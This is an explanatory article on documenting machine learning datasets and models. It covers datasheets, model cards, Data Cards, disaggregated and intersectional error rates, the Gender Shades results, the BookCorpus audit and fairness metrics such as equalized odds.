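# Datasheets, model cards and structured records of bias in machine learning

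## Why datasets and models came to need written records

A datasheet is a set of written answers to standard questions about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. A model card is a short document that describes a trained machine learning model's purpose, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first in March 2018, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the second later that year. Researchers at AT&T and the engineering standards body IEEE have since proposed another kind of record, kept inside an organisation, in which developers enter each check for bias and each attempt to reduce it.

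### Training, testing and the average score

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. To build a smile detector, developers collect photographs, label each one "smiling" or "not smiling", and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. These labelled photographs are the training data. A model can match the training data well by memorising it, so developers hold some data back. In the usual division, described in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), developers fit the model on training data, choose between versions of it on validation data, and save the test data for the end, so that the final score measures performance on examples that weren't used to build the model. Many also run the model on a benchmark, a public dataset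 that other teams use, so that scores can be compared.

Training data shape what a model does, and developers use test and benchmark data to judge how well it does it. Neither set of data necessarily represents the people the model is eventually used on. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly. A model trained and tested on Bostonians can therefore earn a high score that doesn't show how well it would work in Indianapolis.

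A model's main reported score is usually an average that weights each group by its share of the test data. If a group makes up 5% of the test faces, and the model gets all of them wrong and all the others right, the model's overall accuracy is 95%.

Reporting a model's score separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation, may still miss a failure if the groups are defined by only one characteristic at a time. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done this because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white and worked as secretaries, while the Black people it hired were men and worked in the factory. Black women are an example of an intersectional group, which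 is a group defined by two or more attributes together.

### Four things people call bias

*Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a taxonomy of the uses of the word "bias" and notes that writers do not always define it. Four meanings matter for the records developers keep.

Bias can mean skewed data. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the picture came from Pakistan or India. Sampling in proportion to the population does not necessarily help, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the sample, which may be too few examples to learn from.

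Bias can also mean unequal error rates, where a model is wrong more often about one group than another, or unequal outcomes, where one group gets the favourable result more often, whether or not that result is correct. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers and found that researchers persistently confuse the two, and that some cite one as the motive for work on the other. In their definitions, A is the group, Y is the true answer and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Error rates are unequal if the distance between Ŷ and Y differs between groups. Outcomes are unequal if P(Ŷ | A = a) ≠ P(Ŷ | A = a′) for some pair of groups, regardless of Y.

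A model can have equal error rates for two groups and still approve them at different rates. Suppose 80% of one group of loan applicants would repay and 60% of another. A model that predicted every case correctly would have no gap in error rates, but it would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To approve both groups at the same rate, it would have to make mistakes. Comparing predictions with repayments cannot show whether the difference in repayment rates is itself a result of unfair treatment.

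In everyday use, bias means prejudice, in people or in the habits of institutions. NIST, the US standards institute, gave this sense equal standing with the statistical one in its 2022 *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human. Prejudice often enters a model through the labels in its training data. In a hypothetical example from Suresh and Guttag, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose hiring model rates women as less suitable also collects more data on women, but the model does not improve. It had learned from human assessors' ratings of candidates, and the new data contained more of the same ratings.

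Since the remedy depends on the sense, the discussion from here on names the one it means wherever the difference matters.

Two more terms recur in almost every form. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is a concern. A proxy feature is an input that is not itself a sensitive attribute but is correlated with one, as a person's neighbourhood may be with race. Proxy features are the reason that deleting the "race" column often achieves little: the model can recover much of the deleted information from the columns that remain. (Writers also use "proxy" for a label that stands in for something nobody measured. Arrests stand in for crimes, for instance, and police arrest more people where they patrol more.)

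Deleting a sensitive attribute also causes problems, because nobody can work out error rates by group without it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge in the final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" that dataset creators often lack demographic labels, partly for privacy reasons. In medicine, the attribute may belong in the model. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, differ across ethnicities and sexes in complex ways, so a single model that ignores both may not work especially well for anyone. Whether to keep a sensitive attribute is a judgement call, and later readers may well need to know who made it and why.

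### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was the study that did most to make unequal error rates concrete. In April and May 2017, it tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company behind Face++. Existing benchmarks were poorly suited to the task because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned. The proportion was 79.6% in IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% in Adience, another benchmark. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% and 7.4%, respectively.

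"Gender Shades" built a benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. It used binary gender labels because the products it tested returned only "male" or "female". Annotators assigned these labels based on names, titles and appearance. The error rates below are the percentage of faces in each group whose gender a product misclassified.

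| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark (%) | 100 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| Microsoft, error (%) | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++, error (%) | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM, error (%) | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Vendors could truthfully have advertised accuracies of 88% to 94% on a varied set of faces. Those figures would have hidden the fact that IBM's and Face++'s systems failed on about one in three darker-skinned women, at a task where random guessing fails half the time.

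Microsoft's overall error rate is the average of its four group rates, weighted by the shares in the top row: 0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0, or 6.3%. Different shares would change the overall rate even if the software stayed the same. IJB-A held 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. With that mix, IBM's four rates would average about 5% instead of 12.1%, so a company that relied on such a benchmark had little reason to notice the problem. This assumes that the rates would carry over to IJB-A's less orderly photographs, which they probably would not do exactly.

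The study's evidence of unequal error rates is solid. Because the African portraits might have been worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African parliament alone, where image resolution was comparable to Europe's and members' skin types varied most. All three products again did worst on darker-skinned women, and all of Microsoft's errors were on their portraits. The cause is less certain because the vendors had not disclosed their training data. Skewed training data is the likely cause, and Suresh and Guttag take that view, but Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that darker skin went along with facial geometries, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

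The vendors updated their products after these numbers were published and substantially narrowed the gaps, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which then examines image generators in the same way. Microsoft went further in 2022 and announced, in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, that it was retiring the prediction of gender from faces.

The broader pattern has outlasted those products. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested models for eight computer vision tasks on 10,318 photographs of consenting people from 81 countries and areas, and found the largest performance gaps between intersectional groups. The group with the worst results varied by model. Among people of African ancestry, one face detector did worst on a group of men with light skin, while another did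 best on a group of women (the study recorded pronouns, not gender). Nobody could have predicted these results from Gender Shades, so someone has to measure each model and record how it performs.

### Goods without papers

In 2017 almost nobody published structured records of their datasets or models. Buolamwini and Gebru read the documentation for three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found no mention of training data and no results on existing gender benchmarks. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

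Gebru and colleagues wrote in the first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" that many datasets came with little or no account of how they were gathered, whom they represented or what they were good for. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs, was for years the gold standard for face recognition, and one system reported 97.35% accuracy on it without a breakdown by race or gender. Other researchers later estimated that the collection was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The machine learning community rarely discussed provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it, although database researchers had studied it at length.

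Some creators documented their work well. Gebru and colleagues chose Labeled Faces in the Wild and a set of film reviews for their trial datasheets largely because both had exemplary documentation, but they still had to mark some answers as unknown. The field had no agreed list of things to record, so even conscientious creators left gaps that an outsider could not fill later.

Companies were also releasing pretrained models, and tools that let people with little training in machine learning build their own, so more and more people were using datasets made by someone they had never spoken to. As a result, Mitchell and colleagues wrote, the systematic errors that researchers had found in commercial systems came to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected by the errors reported them.

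### The capacitor's datasheet

The remedy came from electronics, where every resistor, capacitor and processor on sale has a datasheet, from two pages for a simple part to more than fifty for a complex one. The capacitor datasheet that Gebru and colleagues reproduced in their draft gives the operating temperature range, the tolerance on the capacitance, a diagram of the pins, and a graph of how the capacitance drifts over 1,000 hours. Engineers need this detail because a one-line description is not enough. Two resistors can obey the same equation, yet temperature limits matter far more for one in a high-voltage circuit than for one on a computer's motherboard. Datasheets also rely on shared tests. The International Electrotechnical Commission, founded in 1906, had some 9,000 standards in force by 2018, including more than ten for types of resistor.

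Like a resistor, a dataset ends up inside systems its maker never saw, where a small flaw can have large effects that are hard to trace. The analogy is weaker on the motive for writing datasheets, as Gebru and colleagues saw. A component maker writes one partly because hardware builders will not buy a part without it, and partly for protection, since a customer who runs the part outside its stated limits has less of a claim if it fails. Dataset creators face neither pressure. In machine learning, failures are harder to see and liability is harder to trace back to a dataset, and practitioners were already training models on data whose limits they did not know. The electronics industry therefore shows how a datasheet can help its reader, but gives much less reason to expect that dataset creators will write one.

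The analogy also determined what kind of document the new forms would be. A capacitor's datasheet describes the part on sale, and buyers don't expect it to list the prototypes that the engineers rejected. Datasheets for datasets and model cards are likewise public documents about a finished object. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, hoping the questions will change what they do, but the creators write most of their answers once the work is complete. Mitchell and colleagues meant the model card to accompany a released model.

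An internal record of bias work lists decisions in the order people made them. For the smile detector, a model card would give the error rate for women in the version that shipped. The internal record would also include the higher error rate from the first test, the engineer's decision to collect more pictures of women, and the result of the second test.

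## The datasheet and its questions

Gebru and colleagues published the final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021. People commonly count 57 questions in it. Seven of those are the same prompt, "Any other comments?", which ends each of the seven groups of questions, so there are 50 actual questions.

| Group | Questions | What creators write down | When they answer |
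|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why they made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid | No set stage |
| Composition | 15 | What each record is, how many there are, what is missing or wrong, whom the data describe | Read before collecting data, answer once collection is complete |
| Collection process | 11 | How and when they got the data, who did the work and for what pay, whether the people in the data agreed | Read before collecting data, answer once collection is complete |
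| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What they changed, whether they kept the raw data, whether others can get the software | Read before starting this work, answer afterwards |
| Uses | 5 | Past uses, possible uses, uses to avoid | No set stage |
| Distribution | 6 | Who will receive the dataset, how, when and under what licence | Before sharing it, even inside the organisation |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who will look after it, correct it and keep older versions | Before sharing it, even inside the organisation |

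A team that reads the consent question while planning its dataset still has time to write a consent form, rather than having to answer "no" after scraping a million photographs.

The answers to some seemingly routine questions show whether a dataset is usable at all. Under composition, creators state whether the dataset relies on outside material, such as web pages, and whether anyone guarantees that the material will stay online. Under preprocessing, they describe how they altered the raw data. Text reduced to a "bag of words" (a count of each word), for example, can't be used for a task that depends on word order. Researchers who can't get the dataset may also be able to build a similar one from the answers about how it was collected.

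Nine of the 50 questions apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading that phrase broadly, so that any text written by people counts.

### The questions that bear on bias

Several questions concern skewed data. Creators state whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, what that set is and whether the sample represents it. If they think it does, they describe how they checked, and if it doesn't, they explain why. A separate question in the collection section covers the sampling strategy.

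The question on subpopulations is weaker. Creators report whether the dataset identifies any, such as by age or gender, and if so, how it identifies them and how the data are distributed among them. But if a dataset has no gender labels, its creators can truthfully answer "no" for gender, even if four in five of the people in it are men. They also don't have to report combinations of attributes, so they could give the share of women and the share of people over 60 without giving the share of women over 60.

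Creators also list data that might be sensitive, such as race, religion, sexual orientation, union membership, health, location and criminal history. The question is partly about privacy, but readers can also use the answer to see which sensitive attributes are available for measuring a model's errors by group. The datasheet has no question about proxy features.

A question about how creators acquired the data also addresses prejudice in the labels, though less obviously. Creators state whether they observed each item directly, took it from people's own reports or inferred it from something else, and whether they validated any reported or inferred data. Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical hiring model had learned from human assessors' ratings, and an honest answer to this question would have pointed to those ratings as the source of the problem.

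Creators say whether they notified the people in the data, reproduce the notice, and say whether those people consented and could later withdraw consent. Consent mainly concerns how creators treat these people, but it also affects the sample, since people who agree may differ from people who refuse.

The uses group contains the most direct question about unfairness. Creators consider whether anything in the dataset's composition or history could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or groups, such as stereotyping or worse service, and what users could do about it. They then list any tasks the dataset should not be used for.

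None of the 50 questions calls for error rates by group. The 2018 draft included a question about the first experiments on the dataset, with a summary of their results, but Gebru and colleagues later dropped it.

### Two years of redrafting

Gebru and colleagues spent about two years developing the questions. They wrote a first set from their own experience and tried it on Labeled Faces in the Wild and the film reviews. They then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies, helped some of the teams write datasheets and noted where the questions failed. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers commented on the public draft, and a team of lawyers reviewed it.

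The product teams' experience led to two changes, one of which was to discourage yes/no answers. In the draft, creators only had to say whether the dataset contained anything offensive. In the final version, they also describe why it might offend. Many of the final questions still begin with "is" or "does", and a hurried writer can still answer in one word, but readers can then see that the requested description is missing.

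The other change broke up the draft's last group of questions, "Legal & Ethical Considerations", because product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they came up at the relevant stage of the work. Questions about consent and notification moved to the group on collection, those about sensitive and offensive content to the group on composition, and those about unfair treatment to a new group on uses.

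Lawyers advised removing a question in the draft datasheet that asked creators whether their dataset complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The answers in Gebru and colleagues' own trial datasheets show the problem with asking it. They wrote that Labeled Faces in the Wild did not comply because nobody had asked the people in it for consent, but consent is only one of several lawful grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, so its absence alone doesn't show that a dataset fails to comply. They also wrote that the film review dataset might comply once names and email addresses had been removed. In the final version, creators instead supply facts that a lawyer could use, such as the text of the notice given to the people in the dataset or the limits on how long the data may be kept.

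The redraft also dropped a question about mitigation. The 2018 draft included a question on whether a dataset unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged a social group, followed by "How was this mitigated?" The final version covers what a user of the dataset could do to reduce such harm, but has no question on what the creators did. The 2018 draft was therefore closer to an internal record of bias work than the version most people now cite, which is awkward for anyone who sees datasheets as the ancestor of such records.

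### Film reviews, with some answers unknown

Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University built the film review collection, known as the polarity dataset, so that researchers could train programs to tell favourable text from unfavourable. Gebru and colleagues, who had no part in making the dataset, filled in its datasheet from the original paper and the notes that came with the files. They later rewrote the datasheet to fit the new questions.

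The answers on labelling are excellent. Pang and Lee's software searched each review for a star rating, used the rating as the label and deleted it from the text. On a five-star scale, four or more stars counted as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, three or more counted as positive and one or fewer as negative. Pang and Lee discarded the reviews in between. From these answers, a developer who wants to classify lukewarm reviews can see that the dataset contains none.

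The datasheet also records that the software sometimes missed half stars, which affected the negative labels. A review of three and a half stars out of four still counts as positive if the software reads it as three. But a review of one and a half stars falls between the thresholds and should be discarded, and misreading it as one star makes it a negative example.

According to the rewritten datasheet, the 2,000 reviews in the latest version of the dataset are "presumably" intended as a random sample of reviews posted to an internet newsgroup, but nobody had tested whether they were representative. The earlier datasheet adds that Pang and Lee kept at most forty reviews per author and otherwise selected reviews arbitrarily. It calls the collection "a highly biased sample" of all texts that express feeling, meaning that the data are skewed, because the reviews are all in English, about films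 and from one newsgroup over a limited period.

Gebru and colleagues marked several answers as unknown because they could not find out who had collected the reviews, what the collectors were paid, when the reviews were collected, whether there had been an ethics review, or how to contact the dataset's owner. They answered "no" to the questions on notice and consent, remarking that people who post in public presumably know that their posts are public. They answered "N/A" to the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's possible impact on the people who wrote the reviews, which could mean either that no such analysis existed or that they thought none was needed.

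The answer about unfair treatment is the poorest. In the draft, Gebru and colleagues answered "Unknown" to the question of whether the dataset disadvantaged a social group. They answered the rewritten question by saying there was minimal risk of harm, because the data were already public and the processed version left out names and email addresses. That sentence came from the draft, where it answered a question about exposing people to harm or legal action. It is a reasonable answer about privacy, but it doesn't address whether a model trained on these reviews would work equally well for text by different groups of people. If the form's inventors can replace an honest "Unknown" with an answer to another question, ordinary users will too.

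Their advice on uses to avoid is better. They warn against using systems trained on the data to make consequential decisions about people without further checks, because all the data are about films.

### What outsiders found in BookCorpus

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, chose BookCorpus, a much harder case than the well-documented film reviews. BookCorpus is a collection of free ebooks from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT gathered it to help a program match film dialogue to sentences in books, and described it in a short paragraph and six summary statistics. Google later used it to train BERT, OpenAI used it to train early GPT models, and by 2021 more than thirty well-known language models had been trained on it.

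Bandy and Vincent got the BookCorpus files from the creators' website through a security hole, which they reported. They then worked through every question on the datasheet. BookCorpus turned out to hold 7,185 different books, not the well-known figure of 11,038, and 2,930 of them appear between two and five times. Another 98 files were empty, and 655 fell short of the creators' minimum of 20,000 words, probably because they had been truncated.

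Hundreds of the books contained notices that restricted copying. One sentence, which appeared 111 times, forbade both commercial and non-commercial redistribution. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated copyright restrictions for many books, though they left the details to copyright experts. The writers had not consented to the use of their work, and one told *The Guardian* that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

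The sample was also skewed toward romance, which made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, duplicates included, but only 16.0% of the books Smashwords listed in April 2021. Bandy and Vincent worried that a language model might learn gender stereotypes from such books, and gave the example of a novel tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female". This is plausible, but they did not test any model for it.

Bandy and Vincent also had to add questions about who wrote the books in BookCorpus, how many authors there were and why they wrote. The standard questions are about the people who assembled a dataset, but BookCorpus depends on thousands of people who wrote novels with no dataset in mind. Bandy and Vincent also compared the mix of genres and religious subjects with that of the wider site. They could not establish the religious viewpoints in BookCorpus itself because they lacked the information on its books.

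The unanswered questions are just as informative. Bandy and Vincent never learned who had collected the books, over what period, or whether the creators had kept the raw text. An outsider who has the files can count duplicates and search for copyright notices years later, but the creators' reasons for their choices are probably lost if they don't write them down.

### Data statements, nutrition labels and Data Cards

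Other groups were designing similar forms at about the same time, and each added something that the datasheet lacked.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, from 2018, are for language data only. They mainly add detail about people: which variety of a language the data contain, who the speakers or writers are, who labelled the data, and in what situation the speech or writing took place. The polarity datasheet gives the language only as English, whereas a data statement would also describe whose English it was. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) credits data statements with reducing the risk of "emergent" bias, which appears when developers use a system in a setting it doesn't suit, but this describes their purpose rather than a measured effect. Gebru and colleagues regard the two forms as compatible and suggest that creators of language datasets add Bender and Friedman's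 questions to their datasheets.

The Dataset Nutrition Label imitates the panel on packaged food, down to the black type on a white background. In the original design, described in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), a user picks modules from a menu, and software fills in as much of each as it can and stores the result in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The software can chart how pairs of variables relate automatically, but a person has to supply most of the metadata. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) describes a second version, which lets readers select what they want to do with the data and see the information relevant to that purpose.

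Google's Data Cards came out of two years of work with 12 of the company's teams, which produced 22 cards. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a template with 31 themes, including known skews, the representation of social groups and evaluations of fairness. Its best idea is to ask about each theme at three levels of detail. For example, creators first tick the sensitive attributes that the dataset contains. For each one, they then say whether they collected it on purpose or somebody could infer it from the rest of the data. Last, they explain why the dataset includes it and how that might affect the dataset's use. The second step comes close to the question about proxy features that the datasheet lacks.

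Pushkarna and colleagues found that tick-box questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Questions that asked why were the hardest, because people had to write down things they knew but had never recorded, but the answers helped both writers and readers judge risks. One team noted on its card that nearly 40% of the age labels in an image dataset were "unknown", and internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable. Discussion showed that the figure was due to how small many of the people were in the pictures, with 30% of the marked regions covering less than 1% of the image. The team added a section to explain this.

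These forms also differ in how much software should fill in. Gebru and colleagues say that writing a datasheet should not be automated, because it is meant to make creators reflect on what they are doing. In 2018 they were building an online survey that would turn creators' answers into a datasheet, but people would still have written the answers. Pushkarna and colleagues would let software fill in counts and statistical summaries, where it is often more accurate than a person, but they report that readers objected strongly to automating fields that contain assumptions or reasons.

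BookCorpus suggests that Pushkarna and colleagues have the stronger argument here. A simple program could have found the 3,853 surplus copies on the day of release without making anyone reflect less. The case against automation is much stronger for questions about reasons and judgements. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes using language models to extract datasheet-style information, such as intended uses and funding, from the documents that already accompany a dataset. This could save readers a lot of searching, but a model can't extract reasons that no one recorded.

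### Where the form breaks down

Almost every answer on a datasheet is free text, and the form has no check for mistakes, which even careful writers make. The draft datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives the number of people as 5,749 in one answer and 5,649 in a table on the next page. Bandy and Vincent give the number of BookCorpus titles that were once free and now cost money as 438 in one answer and 406 in another, though the total price is the same to the cent in both. Pushkarna and colleagues found that dataset creators at Google often copied the finished card of a similar dataset and edited it, which spread errors from the original to the copies. People also wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure of an answer. Free text is also hard to search and compare, which is one reason for later machine-readable formats such as Croissant.

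Missing demographic labels are a deeper problem, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge. In their draft, they pointed out that demographic data may still exist for a group as a whole. For the emails from the energy company Enron, for example, there might be no demographic data on each employee, but there might be figures for the entire workforce. They also advise creators to work with anthropologists and sociologists when collecting data about people, which helps with new datasets but does little for data that has already been scraped.

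Datasheets don't work well for datasets that keep changing. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with each new version if changes are infrequent, but have no recommendation for a dataset that grows every hour. Even a dataset that seems fixed can cause trouble. Bandy and Vincent couldn't be certain that their copy of BookCorpus was the one Google and OpenAI had used.

BookCorpus also shows how little creators can foresee. A datasheet from 2015 could have disclosed the duplicates and the copyright notices, but its creators, who wanted to match books to films, had no reason to warn against training general-purpose language models on it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators cannot anticipate every use and that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias. Others have since added questions for needs that the original form covers only briefly. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards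 For Better Security* (2025) finds that some of the answers are already relevant to security and that only a few more questions are necessary.

A less obvious gap is that the standard question about processing only calls for a description, so creators would have to volunteer the reasons for their decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the datasheet to explain how creators dealt with missing values, including, for example, why they filled in the most common value instead of deleting the incomplete records. This advice is sensible because that choice can change how a small group appears in the data.

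One of Google's teams spent about 20 hours on the documentation for a single card, and more time rethinking the dataset as a result. In their draft, Gebru and colleagues listed deterrents other than time. A frank answer may expose a company to lawsuits or bad publicity, some details are trade secrets, and the burden may be greater for small organisations than for large ones. Some companies may hold a datasheet back until it is perfect, so Gebru and colleagues urge creators to answer what they can.

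They argue that preparing a dataset for release takes far more work than describing it, that a datasheet saves time otherwise spent answering one-off questions, and that a small organisation can use one to show that it is more open than its larger rivals. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the burden, but they measure neither. Creators do most of the work while other people get much of the benefit, so good arguments may not be enough to persuade them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. Such a rule would put dataset creators under pressure similar to what makers of electronic components have always faced from their buyers.

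## The model card and its results for each group

The main part of a model card is its error rates by group, which a datasheet leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card of one or two pages, with nine sections that developers can adapt to their model.

| Section | What developers write down |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its type and version, how it differs from earlier versions, any fairness constraints in its training |
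| Intended use | The uses and users they had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments for which results may vary |
| Metrics | Which measures they chose and why, the decision threshold, how they estimated uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Which datasets they tested the model on, why, and how they prepared them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups |
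| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on people's lives, risks, mitigations |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests, other advice |

Most of these sections help readers interpret the quantitative analyses. Readers learn little from an error rate unless they know what data it was measured on, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend including public test sets that outsiders can also use, with both typical and difficult cases. For example, developers of a model meant for a workplace where most people look alike might test it on one sample that matches the staff and another that includes children and elderly people. If the training data is confidential, developers can give basic facts such as each group's share of the data.

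The model card's ethical considerations section includes a question about mitigation, which Gebru and colleagues dropped from the final datasheet. But it is one of five suggested questions, and developers can answer it by naming a technique. The card has no place to record the options they rejected or who decided.

### Relevant factors and evaluation factors

Relevant factors are the characteristics that developers can foresee affecting a model's performance, and evaluation factors are the ones for which they report results. If the two lists differ, developers explain why. For example, Mitchell and colleagues note that skin type is relevant to face detection, but developers may not have a test set with skin type labels.

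If a card for a face detector gives results only by age and gender and doesn't list the relevant factors, readers can't tell whether the developers overlooked skin type or wanted to test it but lacked the labels. An explanation of why skin type wasn't tested also lets readers judge how serious the obstacle was. A lack of labelled photographs became a weaker excuse after Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark for Gender Shades.

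Factors also include the equipment and the environment. A face detector may do worse with one camera than with another, in low light, or in humid air.

Dividing people into groups is difficult. For race and gender, Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or ones that developers clearly mark as someone else's perception. They also advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts about which groups they may responsibly infer.

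Other fields already reported results by group. Crash testers introduced dummies with typically female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trial results broken down by groups such as age, race and gender.

### Four error rates

A model that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A smile detector produces a true positive (TP) when it labels a smiling face "smiling" and a true negative (TN) when it labels an unsmiling face "not smiling". A false positive (FP) is an unsmiling face labeled "smiling", and a false negative (FN) is a smiling face labeled "not smiling". A confusion matrix is a table of how often each of these four outcomes occurs, and developers can calculate four error rates from it.

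| Error rate | Formula | Meaning for a smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unsmiling faces that the model labels "smiling" |
| False negative rate | FNR = FN / (FN + TP) | Share of smiling faces that the model labels "not smiling" |
| False discovery rate | FDR = FP / (FP + TP) | Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FOR = FN / (FN + TN) | Share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong |

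The false discovery rate (FDR) depends heavily on how common smiles are, so it can differ between groups even when the FPR and FNR do not. Suppose a detector has an FPR and an FNR of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are smiling. The detector correctly labels 450 of them as smiling and mislabels 50 of the other 500, so the FDR is 10%. In the second group, only 100 people are smiling. The detector correctly labels 90 of them and mislabels 90 of the other 900, so half of its "smiling" labels are wrong and the FDR is 50%.

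Some definitions of fairness amount to equality between these rates. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, a model satisfies equality of opportunity if its FNR is the same for every group. It satisfies equality of odds (also called equalized odds) if both its FNR and its FPR are the same for every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) states the condition for equality of odds as

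P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1,

where A is the group, Y the true answer and Ŷ the prediction. With y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates. Since the true positive rate is 1 − FNR, equal true positive rates mean equal FNRs. With y = 0, it compares FPRs. In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), one group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, while both rates are 0.4 for the other group, so the model fails both criteria. If its true positive rates were equal and its FPRs still differed, it would satisfy equality of opportunity but not equality of odds. Neither criterion is the same as the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often groups get the favourable outcome.

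The choice of error rate also depends on whose interests developers consider. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about a low FNR, because they don't want to miss anyone, while the people under surveillance may care more about a low FPR. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers give all the rates and explain which they prioritised and why. Many models produce a score that developers turn into a yes or no with a threshold, and raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Ideally, a digital card would have a slider so that readers could see the results at different thresholds.

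*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data represent the population well but reflect real disparities within it. If some people were more likely than others to be included in the data, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless evaluators state their assumptions about why. A model card has no separate field for these assumptions, but developers could add them to the section on evaluation data.

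### Groups within groups

The following figures are invented. A smile detector is tested on 400 smiling people, with 100 in each combination of age and gender, and the table gives its false negative rates.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Younger | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| All | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The detector misses older women's smiles five times as often as older men's, but a developer who only compared women with men, and older people with younger people, would find no difference. The quantitative analyses on a model card therefore include results for intersectional groups as well as for each attribute alone.

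The number of these groups grows quickly. Two genders, five age bands and six skin types make 60 groups, so a test set of 3,000 photographs would average 50 people per group. Only the smiling people count towards the false negative rate, which may leave 30 or fewer per group.

The approximate 95% margin of error for an FNR is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of actual positives. For an FNR of 10%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 smiling people and 10.7 points with 30. In the smaller group, the detector missed three smiles, and the range runs from just below zero to 20.7%. A rate can't be negative, so the approximation is becoming unreliable. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works better for small samples, runs from about 3.5% to 25.6%, so the detector could miss very few of this group's smiles or about a quarter of them.

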